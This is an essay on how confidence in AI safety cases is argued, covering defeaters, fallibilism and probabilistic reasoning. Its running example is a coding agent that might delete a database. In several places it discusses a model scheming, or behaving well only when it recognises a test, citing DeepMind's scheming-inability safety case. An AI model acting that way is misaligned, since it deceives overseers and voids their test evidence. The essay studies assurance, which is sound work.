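Suppose a reviewer is neutral about the agent, with a credence of 0.5, and the 10,000 tasks raise this to 0.9. The evidence then scores about 0.26, the base-10 logarithm of 0.9/0.5. A score of zero would mean that the evidence is irrelevant, and a negative score that it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call 0.26 rather lukewarm. This seems a little harsh, since the highest possible score for a reviewer who starts at 0.5 is about 0.30.

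The statistician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, used a different comparison. He asked how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

*Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]*

Suppose a safe agent would certainly produce a clean record, and an unsafe agent would do so with a probability of one in nine. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a clean record scores about 0.95 on Good's measure and raises a neutral reviewer's credence that the agent is safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Now suppose an unsafe agent could often tell that it was being tested, and would produce a clean record nine times out of ten. The same logs of 10,000 tasks would then score only 0.05 and raise the reviewer's credence from 0.5 to 0.53. Good's measure is useful because applying it requires the reviewer to consider what an unsafe agent would have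 done.

The measures sometimes rank evidence differently. Evidence that raises a credence from 0.9 to 0.99 scores 0.04 on Keynes's measure, far below the 0.26 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. On Good's measure it scores 1.04, slightly more than the 0.95 for the other rise. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, but expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. They also use the formulas to recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After 10,000 clean tasks, another clean task would not be surprising, whereas a review of the agent's permissions is a different sort of evidence and could add more.

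The company may use a claim as a premise once the weight of the evidence for it passes a threshold, which may differ from claim to claim. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the measures to the claim about what an observation shows, not to the claim that merely reports the observation. Rushby concedes that credible probabilities for these calculations are hard to find, and that skilled people will usually decide without them.

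Experience with an AI safety case supports his view. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and it did poorly on tests of these abilities. The two reviewers who weighed the test results found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The team did not assign numerical probabilities, because these were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged instead that the tests moderately confirmed narrow claims about the test tasks and only weakly confirmed the claims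 about deployment.

### Noetic and graduated defeat

Ten thousand tasks are only a sample of what an agent may meet in use. Rushby calls this kind of weakness *graduated* defeat. The company can choose how far to reduce it by running more tests or longer reviews. In *noetic* defeat, something wrong or missing removes the whole basis of the evidence. If the logs omit the commands that matter, or the company tested a different agent from the one it deployed, testing a million tasks instead of ten thousand would not help. Rushby's rule is to eliminate noetic defeaters and manage graduated ones.

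The rule is useful for AI because people can easily mistake a noetic defeater for a graduated one. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, that is a noetic defeater for ordinary test results. A company that responds by running more tests of the same kind, however many, has misdiagnosed the problem.

### Doubts that may remain

A case can be indefeasible in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense even if people still have doubts about it. For example, engineers may design a spacecraft to survive any two faults and have good evidence that no mission will meet more, but a third fault is always possible. That possibility is a *residual doubt*, a known doubt that people accept because they judge it too small to change the decision. According to the manifesto, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts nobody knows about, or known doubts nobody has consciously addressed.

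Before accepting a residual doubt, the company has to consider how likely it is to have misjudged the doubt and how bad the consequences could be. If the resulting risk is above the threshold for concern, the doubt is an ordinary defeater, and the company must deal with it by changing the system or the argument. Smaller risks can still add up. Ten questions that a code-checking program leaves for people to settle by hand may be acceptable, but 100 may not be. Some doubts, such as warnings about programming style, are usually trivial in any number.

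This makes the standard depend on the decision being made. The doubt about whether test tasks resemble real ones might be acceptable if the agent maintains a hobby club's website with nightly backups, but unacceptable if it works on hospital records, even if the premise and the evidence are the same.

This view also leaves room for abuse, since a company could dismiss any awkward defeater by labeling it a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, recommends recording the reasons for each dismissal so that reviewers can check them. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own argument but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The argument's reviewers replied that the company had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and concluded that nobody could accept the risks on that basis.

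### Unknown unknowns

The most natural objection is that nobody can know that they have thought of everything. Rushby replies that engineers can turn this worry into a claim that needs evidence. If their argument addresses each hazard on a list, they must add a side-claim that the list is complete and support it with evidence about the hazard analysis, such as the method the team used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. He insists that this is legitimate because reviewers can weigh that evidence like any other.

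He is right that it isn't a trick, but it achieves less than the word "deductive" suggests. Anyone can make an argument deductive by adding the premise that nothing else matters, and its quality then depends entirely on the support for that premise.

The support is good in civil aviation. Rushby reports that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that developers had assured to the highest level of the industry's guidelines. He thinks this remains true after the Boeing 737 Max crashes, because the plane's flight-control software apparently did what its requirements specified. The requirements were wrong, and Rushby blames Boeing for failing to follow the separate guidelines that cover them. He likewise attributes the Fukushima nuclear accident to a poor assessment of hazards. These verdicts may be fair, but after an accident it is much easier to name the hazard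 that a diligent team would have found.

AI developers have no comparable record to cite, and the Google DeepMind review shows how quickly outsiders can find what insiders missed. The company's argument assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers, six people working about a day a week for three months, gave the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update from that security firm crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. Searching for defeaters is a good way to review a safety case, but the reviewers found this one so easily that a developer's failure to think of others is weak evidence that there are none.

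### Hempel's provisos

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a problem more basic than missing hazards. The law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature fails if a rigid material encases part of the bar, or if someone is hammering one end flat. Each exception can be added to the law as a proviso, but the list seems endless. If even physicists cannot state their laws completely, it is hard to see how an engineer could state every condition under which a reasoning step holds. Other philosophers of science reject Hempel's conclusion, and Rushby mentions the dispute without trying to settle it.

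His answer is to treat provisos like hazards. The engineers state the assumptions they have chosen and give evidence that these are sufficient. He grants that, in the abstract, nobody can be sure of having found every proviso. But he would rather the engineers commit to a definite list, with the words "this is where we make our stand", than add that there may be other conditions.

In the permissions review, an account without the right to delete cannot delete, provided that the database enforces its own rules, no administrator changes the permissions, and no other program deletes data on the account's behalf. Listing these conditions is better than writing a vague "other things being equal", because a reviewer can add a fourth. But the list does not answer Hempel's logical point, since the claim that it is sufficient may have provisos of its own. Rushby's reply is a good rule for running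 a review, but it leaves the premises open to correction.

### Does a threshold create certainty by decree?

Treating a premise as simply true when its probability is, say, 0.95 may also seem suspicious. The argument no longer accounts for the remaining doubt, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that a premise that crosses the threshold is still only plausible, and so is any conclusion drawn from it. A team can withdraw the premise when a new defeater appears. Similarly, a court can convict a defendant on evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and the conviction has definite consequences, but an appeal can still overturn it.

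The reply works for a single premise, but with many premises the discarded doubts can accumulate. If an argument depends on 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, notes that small doubts about individual premises can become significant in a large argument. The threshold is harmless as long as people keep those doubts in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly add a separate numerical assessment of the whole argument once they have judged it logically sound.

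### When nobody can list the possibilities

The method's most serious limit, which Rushby himself identifies, is that it depends on considering every contingency, so people must be able to know and list the possibilities. He thinks they can for a conventional aircraft, whose designers make conservative choices to keep it predictable. Listing them is harder with machine learning, because it produces software whose internal workings are opaque. A self-driving car also meets other drivers who do unexpected things.

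His slides *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* consider whether engineers should keep the standard and drastically lower the thresholds for evidence, or abandon it and learn from crashes. He likes neither option, and would keep indefeasibility because it obliges people to try to think of everything. He suggests monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup when one of its assumptions fails. Less knowledge may be enough if the backup only has to guarantee something modest. He admits that handing control to a person often works badly. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic.

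In the 2020 paper he goes further and proposes gathering some of the evidence, and even assembling the final argument, while the system is running. Part of the case for the coding agent would then cover its current permissions and tasks, so a decision on Friday would no longer have to rely on a review from Monday.

Guarding an AI system with simpler components has since become central to Bloomfield and Rushby's work. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they require near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. More testing cannot replace that understanding when the required failure rate is very low. Showing by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, as aviation demands for catastrophic failures, would take around 115,000 years of operation. In *AI Assurance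 Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention should move from safe AI to the safe use of AI, the reverse of the current trend. For the company, this means putting its main effort into the gate in front of the database, which people can hope to understand almost completely, and relying as little as possible on claims about the agent's dispositions.

The plan to assemble the argument at run time has advanced less. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) offers a way to revise confidence in an argument while a system operates, but this is still a research proposal. Run-time checks are more established. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists them as one of four layers of assurance for AI agents, alongside work before training, during training and after incidents. It considers them especially important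 because agents can take irreversible actions. If a monitor detects a database deletion too late, it can at most help prevent later ones.

Bloomfield's own recent work also relaxes the demand that premises be true. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) still ask for an indefeasible argument, but they allow it to contain "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for deliberate simplifications that are false but aid understanding. For example, the company might describe its agent as either having or lacking a disposition to delete data, although the agent's behaviour varies with the wording of each request. The company would have to show that this description is true enough for the decision at hand.

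Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to prepare for what they call rupture, when something radically new breaks the framework of the argument and the right response is to re-examine the premises instead of forcing the facts to fit. One warning sign is an argument that holds together only because it draws the system's boundary too narrowly. In one of the two scenarios they used to try the method, a fictional robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent, and its safety case would have this flaw if it left out the employee who runs the agent's scripts. They found that looking for such weaknesses changed the design of the system as well as the argument. They describe their position as fallibilist and treat openness to error as a resource for inquiry.

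## The view that every premise stays open to revision

Fallibilists hold that people can know a great deal even though any belief about the world, however good the reasons for it, could turn out to be false. Philosophers of science developed this view long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI system, to explain how knowledge can be trustworthy if none of its foundations are certain.

### Foundations that people can replace

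In the early 1930s, some members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, hoped to rest science on records of observation that nobody would ever need to revise. Otto Neurath, also a member, thought this was impossible. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Neurath wanted a record of observation to name the observer and the time, much like a line in a log file, as in "at 3:15 Otto saw a table in the room". He held that scientists may discard such a record if it conflicts with enough of what else they accept.

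In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper compares scientific theories to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop driving when the piles are firm enough to carry the building, "at least for the time being", even though they have not reached rock. In the same way, every test of a theory stops at some statement that scientists decide to accept. Popper admitted that this is a kind of dogmatism but thought it harmless, because anyone who doubts the statement can test it in turn. The company with the coding agent stops at the claim that its logging software captures every command. A reviewer who doubts that claim can run 100 known commands and count the log entries.

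Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), went further and argued that observations could never have been independent foundations. His target was "the given", something a person knows without relying on any other knowledge and that supports the rest of what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* sets out the argument in 13 steps, which amount to a dilemma. If the given is not a claim (a bare sensation of green, for example), it cannot support anything, because only a claim can be a reason for another claim. If it is a claim, such as "this is green", it depends on other knowledge.

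The second half of the dilemma needs some defence. A thermometer gives reliable readings, but it knows nothing about the temperature. Sellars thought that a person who reliably says "this is green" likewise doesn't know that it is green unless she also knows that her saying so is a good sign of something green, at least in normal light. People seem to learn general facts like this from earlier observations, which starts another regress. Sellars replied that she needs only to remember now that she was right in the past. At the time, she may just have been trained to say the word, without yet knowing anything.

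Many philosophers find this requirement too demanding, since a small child seems to know that the grass is green without thinking about her own reliability. But it suits a safety case very well, because people who rely on logging software, like people who rely on a thermometer, have to know whether it works.

Sellars concluded that science is rational because it can put "any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". The company, for example, can check the logs against the database's own record of changes, assuming for the moment that the record is correct. Next month it can check that record against a backup. It cannot question every premise at once, because it would have nothing left to check them against. This procedure works badly when one fault affects several premises. If the same faulty monitoring program produces both the logs and the database record, they will agree and both be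 wrong.

### Claims that stand fast

Wittgenstein gives a rival account of where doubt stops. In *On Certainty*, he observed that someone performing an experiment may doubt many things, but not the existence of the apparatus in front of her. She takes its existence for granted, without checking, because she could not do the experiment otherwise. He compared such claims to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. A fallibilist would say that the claim about the apparatus is extremely well supported. On Wittgenstein's account, it is a mistake to ask how well supported it is, because people can give reasons or raise doubts only once claims like this are in place.

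A hinge, or claim that stands fast, can still be false. One of Wittgenstein's examples, from around 1950, was that nobody had ever been on the moon. He thought the whole of physics ruled out believing otherwise, but less than 20 years later Neil Armstrong walked on it. Wittgenstein's account allows for such changes. He compared hinges to a riverbed, which also moves, though more slowly than the water.

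The stated assumptions of a safety case look a little like hinges, because the company asks reviewers to hold its untested assumption about the administrator's password fixed while they examine the rest. But a reviewer who questions this assumption can still carry on with the rest of the review, and the company could check it in an afternoon by going through its login records. Nobody can question a true hinge so easily. People also rarely state their hinges, whereas engineers write an assumption down so that someone can object to it. Calling its assumptions hinges would mainly give a company an excuse not to test them.

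The hinges of a safety case are more likely to be assumptions that nobody wrote down. An engineer who loads a wing until it breaks takes for granted, as firmly as she does the wing's existence, that it isn't behaving better because it is being tested. AI models can sometimes recognise tests, so the same assumption about the coding agent is an ordinary premise that needs evidence, and a reviewer trained on wings might never think to ask for it.

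### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli apply fallibilism directly to AI. They first separate the value judgement in a safety claim from the question of fact. People make a value judgement when they decide how strong a lift's cable ought to be, but whether the cable is that strong is a question of fact. Once they have set the requirement, "this lift is safe enough" describes the world, so it is something people can know.

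Like Rushby, they start from the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief and see the problem that a justified belief can be true by luck. They therefore require the justification to come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Suppose that reading test results usually leads engineers to true conclusions. An engineer who correctly concludes from the results that the agent is safe then knows that it is safe. Her knowledge is fallible because the same process could have led her to a false belief.

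This gives a reviewer less to work with than it may seem. If the agent later erases a customer table without approval, the company never knew that it wouldn't, since nobody can know something false. The claim to know is therefore as open to correction as the claim about the agent. It is also unclear which process the engineer used. Reading software test logs might lead to true beliefs nine times out of ten, but much less often when the software is an agent that can recognise a test. Both descriptions fit what she did, and her reliability depends on which one we choose, which philosophers call the generality problem. Sellars would also require her to know that her process is reliable, and AI safety cases are too new to have a track record that could show this.

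Kaas and Habli say safety claims are fallible partly because of the type of argument that supports them. Safety cases use informal argument, in which a *warrant*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term, justifies the step from the data to the claim. Their main example is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. One developer might tell another that the system is safe because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A clinician would need to hear the warrant, the reason a high score on this measure makes the system safe to use. Most warrants have exceptions. For example, the system may be safe in a hospital that has trained its staff to use it but unsafe in one that hasn't.

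Kaas and Habli contrast this with formal argument, and give Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a conclusion that could not have been false. Gödel showed that a sufficiently complex logic contains truths that can be stated in its language but not proved within the system, whereas Kaas and Habli say that nobody can state these truths in that language. The theorem is as certain as they think, but their mistake shows that people can still be wrong about what it says.

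Even if safety cases did aim at infallible knowledge, Kaas and Habli argue, AI systems would put it out of reach. They give four main reasons:

- *Underspecified function.* Developers cannot say exactly what they want, so there is a gap between the function they intend and the behaviour that training produces.
- *Open settings.* Buyers can put the same general-purpose system to many uses, including ones its developers never considered.
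- *Opacity.* A clinician can see the patient's level of sedation go in and a recommendation come out, but even the designers, with every weight in front of them, may be unable to explain the recommendation.
- *Scale of consequences.* A hospital in Tokyo may use a system trained on patients in London, who may not resemble its own, and a flaw in one underlying model can affect every product built on it.

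None of these four reasons is needed for the conclusion. A lift has a precise function, a fixed setting and a mechanism that any engineer can inspect, yet nobody is infallible about lifts, because an inspector can miss a crack in the cable. The reasons do show that the ordinary, fallible knowledge lift engineers have is hard to get for AI. Kaas and Habli themselves make this point about scale.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) likewise expect some uncertainty to remain because the systems and their surroundings are so complex. They think causal models of both could reduce this uncertainty by allowing more rigorous claims about whether the safety requirements are complete.

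Kaas and Habli grant that some safety claims are infallible, but they consider these trivial. Someone who judges a harm to be almost certain, or severe enough, can say she knows infallibly that using the system will lead to harm. Their example is the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In their account, its proponents accept that a superintelligent AI bent on making paperclips is extremely unlikely for now, but think its consequences would be so severe that neglecting the problem will certainly lead to extinction.

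The example doesn't work, because severity does not raise likelihood. If a disaster that would kill eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. That may justify spending a lot on prevention, but the disaster is still very unlikely. People who worry about extinction don't need to claim that it is certain, and many of them think the probability is far from tiny. Kaas and Habli say that such claims inherit their infallibility from a questionable premise, but a questionable premise is not infallible. A better example would be the claim that if the agent is certain to delete data, then running it will lead to a deletion. This claim cannot be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the agent, though one such example does not prove that every certain claim is useless.

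### Confidence by removing doubts

If no premise is certain, reviewers need another way to tell a strong case from a weak one. Goodenough and colleagues use *eliminative induction*, which they take from Francis Bacon. In this method, confidence in a claim grows as people find reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons are false. A successful test adds confidence only if it removes a particular doubt. If a team has eliminated *i* of the *n* doubts it has identified, its confidence is written *i*|*n* and read "*i* out of *n*". The notation is not a fraction, and 2|4 differs from 1|2 because two doubts remain in the first case and one in the second.

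The method is now called eliminative argumentation. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, presents this kind of challenge as a remedy for confirmation bias, and gives the example of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that was lost with everyone aboard on a mission in Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the accident inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. This attitude is harder to maintain while listing ways the aircraft might be unsafe.

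Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare their measure of confidence, a count of eliminated doubts, with probability. Their example is a program with four blocks of code, each of which might contain a gross error that would make every run through it fail. A single test runs through three of the blocks and succeeds. If each block had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such an error, the test raises the probability that the program has none only from 0.996 to 0.999. The count of eliminated doubts goes from 0|4 to 3|4, and it is clear which block is still untested. Goodenough and colleagues find the count more informative. It leaves out how rare gross errors are, which a manager would want to know, but for a new kind of AI agent that may not be known.

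For the coding agent, a short list of doubts about the top claim might look like this:

| Reason for doubt | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The logs may omit some commands | Compares them with the database's own record of changes | Eliminated |
| The server may be running a different model | Fingerprints the weights in the server's memory | Eliminated |
| The test databases may have been too small | Repeats 500 tasks on a full copy of the live database | Eliminated |
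| The agent may have recognised the tests | Nothing yet | Open |
| An employee may run a script in which the agent has put a deletion | Nothing yet | Open |

The company's confidence is 3|5. Goodenough and colleagues say that a team that cannot eliminate a doubt can only fix the system or change the claim. If a device sometimes fails in the cold, its makers can repair it or claim only that it works above freezing. Here the company could make scripts go through the gate as well. Or it could claim only that the agent will not itself carry out an unauthorised deletion, but that claim would be of little use to a customer whose records a script had erased.

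Unlike the list, the score is not useful. Another company could also score 3|5 with two trivial doubts left open, such as whether the testers had dated their forms correctly. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure would account for how likely or important each doubt is, but they left this to later work. The score also depends on how people divide up the doubts. The company could split the doubt about the logs into three, covering long commands, background commands and commands issued during a restart. If it answered all three with the same comparison, its score would rise to 5|7 although it had learned nothing new. The four-block program has only two paths, so the same test would score 3|4 in an argument about blocks but 1|2 in an argument about paths. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the scores of different arguments.

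Doubts that nobody has listed are a bigger problem. If the company had not thought of scripts, it would have scored 3|4, and if it had also missed test recognition, it would have scored 3|3, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. A careless search for doubts can therefore produce a better score than a careful one. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues include the doubt that the team has overlooked some design error, but this counts as only one doubt in the score, however many errors the team may have missed.

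In practice, the open doubts matter more than the score, as Goodenough and colleagues themselves say. Diemert, who has prepared many such arguments for industry, recalls that the doubts found in one of them delayed the opening of high-risk infrastructure. He also cites a study in which a generative AI model suggested defeaters for real safety cases, and people judged about a quarter of them to be useful challenges. That is a decent rate, since a reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes and a good one may raise a doubt the whole team had missed.

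### A gap of unknown size

The main objection to this approach is that an argument with admitted gaps may have a hidden flaw of any size, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby demand deductive steps. The two open doubts about the agent may be minor, or one of them may make the 10,000 test tasks almost worthless as evidence, and a score of 3|5 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

A fallibilist can reply that a deductive argument has the same gap, but in its premises. If the company adds the premise that the agent did not recognise the tests, nobody has more reason to believe that premise than they had to dismiss the original doubt. Either way, people have to investigate the agent to find out how serious the flaw is.

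This reply is correct about the logic, but fallibilists also rely on something outside logic, which is that mistakes come to light before they do too much harm. Scientists can usually tolerate being wrong because a refuted theory seldom hurts anyone, and Neurath's sailors can replace a rotten plank only while the ship is afloat. If the company keeps good backups, it may lose an afternoon to an unauthorised deletion, after which its engineers can work out which premise was false and correct it. In that case, it can reasonably run the agent with a few doubts unresolved. Without backups, the company may not learn that a premise was false until its customers' records have been permanently lost.

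## The view that premises should carry probabilities instead of certainty

The company's score of 3|5 shows how many doubts remain, but not how likely the agent is to delete a customer's records. Supporters of the probabilistic view would calculate that likelihood from their credences in the premises, none of which has to be certain. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought this could not work, because if anything is probable, something must be certain.

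### Lewis and Reichenbach

Peijnenburg and Atkinson, in *Grounds and limits*, trace Lewis's claim to 1929. He held that a claim is probable only relative to some ground, and that a ground that is only probable needs a further ground. Unless the series ends in a certainty, he argued, the probability of the original claim can only be zero. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, called this "a remnant of rationalism". The two argued about it for more than 20 years, and the debate ended with Lewis challenging Reichenbach to produce an endless series of probabilities that gives any number other than zero.

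Multiplication seems to support Lewis. If each claim has a probability of 0.99 given the next, multiplying along the chain gives only 0.00004 after 1,000 links. But this leaves out the cases in which a claim is true although its ground is false. The agent may be harmless, for instance, even if the logs that convinced everyone are worthless. The rule of total probability counts both kinds of case:

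*P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B)*

Multiplying the 0.99s uses only the part before the plus sign. Reichenbach pointed out that Lewis had forgotten the rest.

### Learning from uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the same rule to describe how people should change their minds. On the standard account, someone who observes E raises her credence in E to 1 and adjusts her other credences to match. But no later observation can lower a credence of 1 by the same method, so the standard account treats every observation as incorrigible, even a log entry written by faulty software.

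Jeffrey's rule lets an observation move the credence in E to any new value:

*New P(A) = P(A | E) × new P(E) + P(A | not-E) × new P(not-E)*

Suppose a reviewer's credence that the agent is safe is 0.9 if the logs are complete and 0.5 if they are not. She starts with a credence of 0.6 that they are complete, so her credence that the agent is safe is 0.74. Then a tester runs 100 known commands and finds all of them in the log. This raises her credence that the logs are complete to 0.95 and her credence that the agent is safe to 0.88. Later, an engineer thinks he remembers a command that the log lacks, and the two credences drop to 0.3 and 0.62.

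The rule works only if the 0.9 and the 0.5 stay fixed while her opinion of the logs changes. The rule also doesn't determine whether 100 successful commands justify a probability of 0.95 or 0.8, so she has to judge that herself.

Jeffrey's radical probabilism holds that there is "probability all the way down". Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2006), in *Probability all the way up*, add that people who start out uncertain will stay uncertain however often they update, unless the data logically exclude every alternative. If they are right, no amount of testing will raise the probability of a premise about the agent's dispositions to 1.

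### An endless chain of reasons

Atkinson and Peijnenburg have answered Lewis's challenge by showing that an endless chain of reasons can give its first claim a definite, high probability. Most philosophers assume that such a chain is absurd, according to *Epistemic Foundationalism and Aristotle's Principle of the Absolute* (2010).

For example, suppose a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she didn't. If the mother has the trait with probability *q*, the daughter has it with probability 0.99*q* + 0.04(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 0.04 + 0.95*q*. In an endless line of ancestors, all with the same two conditional probabilities, mother and daughter must have the same probability *p* of having the trait. So *p* = 0.04 + 0.95*p*, which gives *p* = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

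The same reasoning shows what happens in a long chain that does end. Each link shrinks the distance from 0.8 by 5%, so the last claim matters less and less:

| Links in the chain | Probability if the last claim is certainly true | Probability if the last claim is certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Lewis is right about some chains. If a bacterium had the trait only if its mother did, the 0.04 would become 0, and the probability would fall towards zero as the chain grew.

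The obvious objection is that the conditional probabilities have become the foundation. The line gains the trait at a rate of 0.04 and loses it at a rate of 0.01 (1 − 0.99), and 0.8 is the balance between the two. Someone who doubts the 0.8 will want to know how anyone arrived at 0.99 and 0.04, and hearing about more ancestors won't tell her. *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, a reply to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, accepts their mathematics but argues that it does not count against foundationalism, which is compatible with endless chains.

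I think the result falls between the two sides, because the argument still has a foundation but it doesn't have to be certain. A biologist can estimate the 0.99 and the 0.04 by counting bacteria, and she can be slightly wrong about both without reducing the answer to zero.

The top row of the table is the relevant one for the company, because a safety case has perhaps three or four links between a test log and its top claim, not 100. With so few links, the premise at the end still makes an enormous difference, so someone has to check it.

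### Adding up the doubts

The top claim in a safety case may also depend on many premises at once. If 20 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Multiplying this way requires independence, but the *sum-of-doubts* bound holds however the premises depend on one another: the probability that at least one is false is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Here that sum is 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, so the probability that all 20 are true is at least 0.80. At the other extreme, if all 20 rely on the same monitoring program and are true exactly when it works, the probability that all are true is 0.99.

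These figures are about the premises. If the reasoning is deductive, the top claim has a probability of at least 0.82, and possibly more, because it may be true even when a premise is false. A company that reported 0.82 as its confidence in the agent would be making Lewis's mistake. If it thinks the agent has an even chance of being safe when some premise is false, its confidence should be 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91.

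### The chance that the argument is wrong

The forgotten term can also make things look worse. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that the risk of some disaster is extremely small, such as those about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They pointed out that the argument itself may be flawed, and that the risk is then:

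*P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose engineers argue that a risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but an independent review that halved the chance of a flaw would also halve the risk.

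Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend the same formula in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold. Some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. Even someone who gave the managers' estimate a 99% chance of being right, and the engineers' estimate 1%, should have put the risk at about one in 9,000, eleven times the managers' figure.

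### How 0.9 can cover 100 million flights

Regulators require that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that none will happen in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may be 100 million to a billion flights. It seems that only near-certainty could support such a claim. Rushby explains why it doesn't have to, using an equation from the reliability researchers Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo:

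*P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ*

Here *p* is the credence that the software has no faults, and *f* is the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have faults. Software without faults never fails, so if *p* is 0.9, the probability of no failure in *n* uses is at least 0.9, however large *n* is.

The manufacturer could reach the same 0.9 from a failure rate alone only by showing that the software fails no more than about once in a billion flights, which it could never do by testing. Reviewers can much more easily reach 90 per cent confidence that a program has no faults, by examining the requirements, the design and the code.

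Rushby does not think that 0.9 is enough by itself. If regulators approve ten aircraft types on this basis, they should expect one to have faulty software, and if that software fails once in a million flights, it will almost certainly fail in 100 million flights. Confidence in the faulty case therefore has to come from experience of the software operating without failure. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out which value of *f* gives the worst prediction, so an engineer who doesn't know *f* can still make a conservative one. If *p* is 0.9 and the software has already completed a tenth of the planned uses without failure, the worst-case probability that it completes the rest without failure is about 0.93.

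Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar comparison. After a system has run for a number of hours without failure, an engineer who knows nothing else about it can give it only an even chance of running that long again. If he began with 95% confidence that it had no critical faults, he can expect it to run ten times as long again. Manufacturers don't make ten million test flights before selling an aircraft, because on the first day they need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months. The record of those aircraft then supports the next stage.

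This reasoning works better for the gate in front of the database than for the agent. The gate is a small program, so a careful reviewer could become 90% confident that it has no faults. The agent has a fault if any request that people might make would lead it to delete data without authorisation, and few reviewers would be 90% confident that no such request exists. A clean record also helps less for the agent, because the calculation assumes that future requests resemble past ones, and an attacker will look for requests that don't. If the company replaces the model every month, much of the record also stops applying each time.

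### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined 12 of them. Five use Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how some probabilities depend on others. Six use theories of evidence that keep disbelief separate from ignorance, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the answers still made sense.

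Graydon and Holloway found changes that gave implausible results in nine of the 12 methods. (Rushby writes that all 12 failed, but the other three came without an example that they could use.) One method took as an input the confidence that a list of hazards was complete. It gave 90% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list was 99.9%, and still gave 86% when confidence in the list was 0.1%.

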